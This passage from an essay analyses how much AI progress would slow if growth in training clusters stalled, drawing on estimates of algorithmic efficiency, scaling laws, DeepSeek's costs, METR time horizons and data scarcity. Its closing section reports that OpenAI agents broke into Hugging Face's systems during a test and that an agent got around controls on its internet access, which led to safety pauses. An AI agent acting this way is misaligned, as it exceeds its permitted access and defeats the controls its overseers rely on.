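| Epoch AI | all training compute, including later stages | about 10 times | 2–50 times |

The newest estimate is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli (2026) reached it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by pooling four earlier results. Tadepalli gave half the weight to efficiency gains in running models, because the paper is about how many AI researchers could run on a fixed stock of chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

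OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does substantially better on a test of general knowledge. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve two- to fivefold a year. Threefold a year is therefore a cautious figure for the frontier, and much higher rates are possible.

### How much faster algorithms would have to improve

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows by a factor of:

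5 × 3 = 15 a year

Suppose spending on clusters levels off, and compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, by a factor of 1.4 a year. Effective compute then grows by:

1.4 × 3 = 4.2 a year

To restore the old rate, algorithms would have to improve by a factor of 15 ÷ 1.4, or almost 11, every year.

To go from 3 to 10.7, researchers would have to halve the compute needed every 3.5 months, instead of about every 7.6 months as they do now. That is 2.2 times as fast, rather than 3.6 times, because the gains compound. The table repeats the calculation for higher estimates of algorithmic progress.

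| Algorithmic gain per year today | Effective compute growth today | After cluster growth slows | Gain needed to restore it | Speed-up in algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 4.2 times | 10.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 times | 30 times | 8.4 times | 21 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 50 times | 14 times | 36 times | 1.6 times |

Forecasters often multiply the rates in this way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies 1.5 by 2.5 for the growth of compute, multiplies that by 3 for algorithms, and rounds 11.25 down to 10. This calculation is useful for predicting a slowdown only if algorithms would keep improving at the same rate after clusters stopped growing.

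### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that better algorithms would not take the place of larger clusters. They trained small language models, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and tested common improvements one at a time. Most improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the usual design before the transformer, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

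The transformer's advantage was much larger in bigger runs. To reach a modest level of accuracy, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the compute of a notable 2023 model, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. They attribute the total as follows:

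- The move from LSTMs to early transformers gave a factor of 352.
- Training smaller models on more text, as the Chinchilla study recommended, gave a factor of 3.7.
- Everything else gave a factor of about 2.6.

The first two changes account for 88% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. Both help more as training runs get larger. The remaining 2.6-fold gain over eleven years is only about 9% a year. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* credited the transformer with about a fifth of the total gain.

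Steady growth in compute can thus look like steady progress in algorithms. Prediction errors fall as compute grows, and they fall faster for transformers than for LSTMs. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and a modern transformer's efficiency gain over an LSTM grows 63% a year. The gain therefore grows by a factor of about 2.2 for every tenfold increase in compute, without any new algorithmic discoveries. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the modern version stays twice as efficient as compute grows.

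If the result holds for current models, slower cluster growth would do more damage than the calculation above suggests. With compute growing 1.4-fold a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by only about 12% a year instead of 63%. Researchers would also find it harder to recognise methods that work well only at large scale, because these methods can look unremarkable in small tests. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small experiments but fail in large ones.

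But the evidence is still thin. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP each, so applying them to a 2023 model means extrapolating by a factor of more than 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in training data, and they left out reinforcement learning and everything else since 2023. Models also improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

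Epoch AI suspects that better data account for much of the progress people attribute to algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithms had become ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two networks are fairly similar. The training text, by contrast, has changed enormously. Developers now filter it heavily, generate some of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they want a model to do. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data. Gains from better data may depend less on bigger clusters, but nobody has measured this.

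### What DeepSeek's low costs left out

Many people took the Chinese company DeepSeek's models as proof that large clusters were unnecessary. In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the company estimated that training cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.79 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed $2 an hour. It later reported that the reinforcement learning used to turn V3 into R1, its reasoning model, cost $294,000.

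V3's training compute was about as low as the existing trend would suggest. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so at six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so V3 used about a sixth as much. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, and if the compute needed to match it fell threefold a year, it would have dropped to about a seventh in that time. V3 used slightly more than that but was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was probably only somewhat ahead of the trend.

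The headline cost of $5.6 million is much less than a company would have to spend to become able to train such a model. DeepSeek said that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, and it counts the cost of renting chips rather than buying them. V3 trained on about 2,000 chips, which would cost about $100 million to buy and house at $49,000 per chip, the cost for a complete American H100 campus. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs used 10–23% of research computing. If DeepSeek was similar, it spent around $25–60 million on computing to develop V3.

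The $294,000 cost figure for R1 has the same problem, since it does not include V3. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, which Epoch AI considers less surprising if software improves several times a year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. Either way, DeepSeek was catching up, and it knew that reasoning models worked because OpenAI had already released one.

Chinese developers have since scaled up. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. Government testers in Britain and the United States found that it still trailed the leading closed models on cyber tasks. It achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in none of 41 tests, while the best closed models averaged about 20. Cyber tasks are only one kind of ability, and the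 testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capability. But the gap illustrates why the low cost of catching up is a poor guide to what it costs to lead.

### Why companies spend the savings on more compute

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. Running a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a common knowledge test became over 280 times cheaper between late 2022 and late 2024, or about 17-fold a year, according to figures in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026). For other tests and performance levels, the annual drop ranges from 9-fold to 900-fold.

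Better algorithms account for only part of this. Prices also fall because of competition and cheaper hardware, and because companies train small models for longer so that they cost less to run. To isolate the effect of algorithms, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) looked at models that anyone can download and run, where competition between providers keeps prices close to costs, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli reports that this left a gain of 3.2 times a year on a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

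Yet *The Price of Progress* also found that running benchmarks on the newest models had become more expensive. These models are often larger, and they reason at length before they answer. If the cost of a given amount of useful work falls to a quarter in a year, but the best new model does ten times as much work on each question, an answer costs 2.5 times as much.

A developer that can train last year's model for a third of the price could keep the savings, but its rivals would use the same methods to train something better, and its customers would probably switch to them. The developer therefore does better to spend the same budget, or a larger one, on a more capable model. Methods that work best at large scale strengthen this incentive because they make each extra dollar of compute more productive.

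*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* makes a related argument that scaling depends on efficiency gains. Each further improvement in performance takes a bigger increase in compute than the last, so without regular gains in efficiency, larger training runs would soon cost more than they were worth.

Companies have kept using more compute as algorithms have become more efficient, but they may not have had to. If a lack of power or money stopped them from building larger clusters, they would have more reason to look for methods that save compute. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5, using new reinforcement learning methods to improve on GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run.

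### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Past gains in efficiency required rapidly growing research efforts. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Using this and his efficiency estimate, he finds that doubling the total research ever done makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, though the uncertainty is large. If staff numbers stopped growing, each year's work would increase that total by a smaller percentage. Under the same relationship, and ignoring duplicated effort, efficiency would improve about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

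Researchers also need chips for experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily extra researchers can make up for missing chips. If it is above 1, researchers can largely replace compute, perhaps by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, a shortage of either soon holds back research. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, just as each bicycle needs one frame and two wheels.

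*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other.

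By this measure, the elasticity is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that elasticity, if researchers and compute are equally important to begin with, ten times the research labour on the same chips would produce about 4.6 times as much research.

However, experiments need to get bigger as models do. An experiment of the size run in 2016 may not predict much about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate that counts the experiments a company can afford to run near the size of the largest models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, ten times the research labour would produce no more research unless the company could also run more large experiments.

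We can't tell from the data which estimate is better. There are only 27 yearly observations, and several of the wages are guesses based on job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction doesn't matter, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

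The second estimate is less discouraging for algorithms than it first appears. Large experiments become scarce in it because the largest models keep growing. If those models stopped growing, a near-frontier experiment would stop needing more computation, and a company whose chips became 1.4 times as productive each year could run 1.4 times as many such experiments as the year before. Slower cluster growth would hurt research more if it reduced the total supply of chips than if companies merely put fewer of them into a single run.

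### AI systems as researchers

AI systems might supply the extra research labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two feedback loops. Better algorithms can make further ones easier to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which can help improve the algorithms. If the loops are strong enough, progress could accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips.

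Evidence from inside the companies does not yet show algorithmic progress accelerating enough to replace the lost growth in compute. That would take a speed-up of about 1.6 to 2.2 times, depending on how fast algorithms already improve, though a smaller one would offset part of the slowdown. Anthropic, whose staff use its Claude models heavily, found no sustained doubling of its pace in September 2026. That pace is not quite the same measure, since it also depends on the company's growing supply of chips. Outsiders have little to check such findings against. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each one, but published only the totals.

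Tadepalli models what a lasting acceleration in progress would require. AI must learn to do more kinds of research tasks and also do more work with each chip. If it only became more efficient, the tasks that still needed people would limit progress. If it only learned new tasks, the same chips would have to cover more work. Efficiency must at least double with each doubling of cumulative research to keep progress accelerating. In his central estimate, it slightly more than doubles, and the range of tasks grows by easily enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not a probability, since it reflects the ranges he chose, and the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty.

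His model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips for their experiments or for training, a large omission that he acknowledges. Cunningham and colleagues list both as possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and data. Whitfill and Wu think an explosive acceleration is plausible if research labour can replace compute, and fairly implausible if it can't. Epoch AI leans towards seeing compute as a strong constraint, because so much past progress may have come from scaling up a few methods. But it doesn't rule out that AI researchers could find methods that work much better at the existing scale, or build better training tasks, which may need less compute to test.

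## How much would AI progress slow if cluster growth slowed?

Models would keep improving even if clusters almost stopped growing, because chips would still get cheaper and training methods would still get better. How much progress would slow depends on how much models gain from extra compute.

### What ten times the compute buys

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A certain and correct prediction adds nothing to the loss, and a 50% prediction adds 0.69. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual formula for how loss falls as compute grows:

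loss = *L*∞ + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

*C* is training compute. *L*∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible error, and the exponent *α* sets how fast it falls. Kaplan and colleagues made the first systematic study of such laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). With an exponent near 0.05, the value usually associated with their work, ten times the compute leaves:

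10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89

of the reducible error, a cut of about 11%. Halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the same figure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and called it "a pretty bad scaling relationship", though one that has held across many orders of magnitude. The formula is a summary of experiments, and the exponent can change from one range of compute to another, so a value from 2020 may not apply to the runs of 2030.

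At this exponent, fivefold yearly growth in compute cuts the reducible error by 7.7% a year, and 1.4-fold growth cuts it by only 1.7%. Threefold yearly gains from algorithms would soften the difference, since effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year instead of 15-fold, and the error would fall by 6.9% a year instead of 12.7%. On that simple estimate, progress would continue at a little over half its old speed.

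### From prediction errors to abilities

An 11% cut in error can matter more than it sounds, because an average over all text can hide large gains on rare topics. One reply to *Slowdown After 2028* points out that the world contains a huge number of individually rare things. A model that has learned everything common still does poorly on things that appear once in a hundred billion tokens and, after learning those, on things that appear once in a trillion. Learning one of these barely changes the average loss, but it determines whether the model can help someone who asks about it.

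Errors also compound over long tasks. If a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time and can't recover, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 61%.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. In the same example, an 11% cut in the error rate would lengthen the tasks the model finishes half the time by only about 12%. But in the model families discussed below, ten times the compute went with tasks nearly three times as long. The weakest step in any forecast of a slowdown is predicting useful abilities from loss. Nobody has a theory that connects the two, so forecasters measure how they have moved together and assume the pattern will continue.

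High test scores don't guarantee usefulness either. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wanted. Most of the user feedback Zvi collected in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* was negative.

### The trend through 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration slightly earlier, to April 2024, and finds that growth almost doubled.

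| Released | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 143 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |
| By November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The last score, from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, is above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The record rose 24 points in about 15 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, or 19 a year, so progress doesn't appear to have slowed.

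Cluster growth hasn't slowed yet, so we can't tell from the trend what would happen if it did. Companies trained their 2026 models on sites they had committed to one to three years earlier. Developers also keep the training compute of most recent models secret, so outsiders can't separate the effect of compute from everything else. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretrained models has fallen over time. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is the quantity the scaling law predicts. But the fall in perplexity still combines the gains from compute with those from better data and methods.

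Older models give a rough idea of how much index scores depend on compute. Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the largest, with 405 billion parameters, used about 50 times the compute of the smallest, with 8 billion. It scores 13.6 points higher, or 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. In the Llama 2 family, a tenfold increase added about 15 points. At these rates, compute growing fivefold a year would add 6–11 points a year, and compute growing 1.4-fold would add 1–2. If everything else stayed the same, frontier progress would slow from 14 points a year to 6–10.

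That range depends on the assumption that the compute used to train the best models has grown fivefold a year. GPT-5 scored 12 points above GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so other improvements accounted for most of the progress for a time. The smaller training compute's share of past progress, the less a slowdown in cluster growth would slow AI progress.

### Forecasts that include a slowdown

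METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would change that rate.

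Their model assumes that the horizon depends only on effective compute, and that the compute a company spends on experiments is the only input to better algorithms:

horizon = *F*(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

growth in efficiency = (*λ*/*β*) × growth in experimental compute

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth means growth in the logarithm, so a quantity that doubles half as often has half the growth. Since compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

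As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share a training recipe but differ in compute. A common slope of about 0.45 accounted for 91% of the variation within the families. At that slope, ten times the compute made the horizon 2.8 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, because there were only two families, the returns seemed to flatten at the highest levels of compute, and most of the horizons came from converting scores on other benchmarks.

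For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Growth slows from about 2028 in those projections, and they assumed that it stays at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
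| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late.

The steady trends are weaker evidence for the model than they seem, because research staff and spending on data also grew throughout those years, and the trends could also fit a model in which either of them drives progress. When Whitfill and colleagues included staff in the model, with OpenAI's research staff still growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The spending projections also predate the rapid rise in AI revenue during 2026, so the slowdown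 may begin later than projected.

Their forecast covers all the compute a company uses for research, while the argument for a limit is about the largest clusters, which is an important difference. The table compares three cases in which the growth of training compute slows from fivefold a year to 1.4-fold a year. The second and third cases use Whitfill and colleagues' equations.

| What slows | What happens to algorithms | Speed of progress compared with before |
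|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | They keep improving threefold a year | 53% |
| All research compute | They depend on compute and on staff, who keep growing in number | 31% |
| All research compute | They depend only on compute | 21% |

The first row roughly describes a company that can't build a larger single system but can keep adding chips elsewhere. The lower rows are more realistic if power, money or chip production limits the whole fleet.

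### When a slowdown would become visible

If cluster growth slowed, AI progress would slow only after a delay. In another reply to Nesov's post, a commenter argues that if compute growth falls sharply by 2029, AI progress will become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. Companies need time to learn how to use a much larger system, find data for it and avoid ruining the training run. Researchers with a fixed set of chips would also run out of easy gains only gradually. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both chips and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow to half its rate, partly because companies would learn to use what they had better.

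Tadepalli's estimates point to a similar delay. They imply that if research staff stopped growing, algorithmic progress would be a little under half as fast by the second year. Whitfill and colleagues leave out the time between getting chips and releasing a model, and in their equations algorithmic progress can adjust within months. If the commenter is right, the nearer milestones would be delayed less than the table suggests.

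If investors lost confidence, sites that are already funded could keep the largest clusters growing for another two or three years, and the effect on new models might not be visible until two or three years after that.

Ord expects progress to slow sooner, for other reasons. In an early 2026 comment in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he predicted appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. Much of the improvement in recent models comes from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every answer, and those costs are growing very quickly. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, and companies concentrate it on the abilities they care most about, so Ord thinks benchmarks have become a less reliable guide to everything they don't test. He expected new chips to make the trend harder to see in 2026.

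The results of 2026 don't contradict him, since he didn't predict a slowdown that year and most benchmarks don't account for cost. Zvi notes that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its most expensive setting. It ties with its rivals one setting lower.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that even if AI investment stops growing as a share of the economy, cheaper hardware and better algorithms will multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years. That is true if algorithms keep improving at their current pace. It would still be a lot of progress, but slower than the old rate of 15-fold a year, at which a tenfold increase takes ten months.

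### Whether automated research comes first

These forecasts would fail if AI systems took over much of AI research before the slowdown began. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen and present their results as valid only until it does. In its original study of time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expects compute limits to slow the trend "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms partly making up for it. METR also expects substantial automation of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours.

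The study's simplest extrapolation starts from o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024. If that horizon doubles every 218 days, it would pass 20 hours around the end of 2027 and reach a month of working time in late 2029. Automation would then begin just before the slowdown that Nesov and OpenAI's projections place around 2028. A difference of a year or two in either date would change the outcome.

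AI agents are further behind on real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that the real tasks agents can complete are far shorter than the benchmarks imply, and that the length of tasks they can complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts require.

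He is right about the level, but how fast it has grown depends on how much reliability a task needs. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. So at these low success rates, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Gains have been slower at the high reliability a company would need before letting agents do its research unsupervised.

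OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. By that rough measure, having the agents is equivalent to having about 1.4 times the compute. If compute grows 1.4-fold instead of fivefold, a company falls behind the old trend by a factor of 3.6 in the first year, so the agents of 2026 would not make up the difference, though later agents might. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that evaluators now believe Anthropic's pace has doubled, which would make the company's September finding out of date. A slowdown in chip supply would remove part of any such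 gain.

### Running out of text

Training data could become scarce before clusters stop growing. A model that activates one in 32 of its parameters for each token needs about six times as much text per active parameter as a model that uses all of them. Nesov therefore raises Llama 3's 40 tokens per parameter to 240. For the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP of his 2028 system, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives:

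6 × *N* × 240*N* = 5 × 10²⁸, so *N* ≈ 5.9 trillion active parameters

At 240 tokens each, that is about 1,400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text before 2023. Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba say they trained models released in 2025 on 36–40 trillion tokens.

Companies can train on the same text several times. In 2023 experiments that Nesov cites, repeating text up to about five times was nearly as good as using five times as much new text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. Forty trillion tokens used five times would give 200 trillion, half of what he estimates a sparse model trained on all of Abilene would need. The 2028 model would need 100 trillion tokens used 14 times, which he expects to work poorly.

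Those experiments used fewer than a trillion tokens. One commenter suspects that today's much larger datasets already repeat themselves in substance, since a model learns little from the twentieth explanation of an equation that it didn't learn from the tenth. If so, companies would gain less from repeating data than the experiments suggest. But in the same experiments, training twice on the better half of a dataset worked better than training once on all of it, so a company short of good text should repeat its best material before adding worse.

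Synthetic data could add to the supply of training data. Models trained on their own unfiltered output can get worse with each generation, an effect known as model collapse. The results should be better where a program can check each answer. For example, a model could try a mathematics problem a hundred times, and developers could use the correct solutions to train the next model to solve it on the first attempt. Outside mathematics and programming, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment or a product test, which is slow and expensive.

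In 2025, it was unclear whether this cycle could take a model beyond the abilities it gained in pretraining. Nesov cites a study that gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, which suggests that the training mainly made existing abilities more reliable. Later results in mathematics make a low limit on what this training can add seem less likely, at least where a computer can check the work. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems in the field, in a form that software can verify.

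A shortage of text would therefore probably make each unit of compute less productive long before adding compute stopped helping. Progress would slow more than we would expect from the compute figures alone, especially in subjects where answers are hard to check.

### Pauses for safety

Companies can also slow down by choice. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around controls on its internet access. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Both companies paused because of safety concerns, not cost.

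Pauses this short hardly affect the trend. At 14 index points a year, two weeks without progress would leave the index about half a point behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models that autumn. A longer pause would need an agreement between companies or a law, since any company that stopped alone would fall behind. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since set out what he thinks such a law should contain, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
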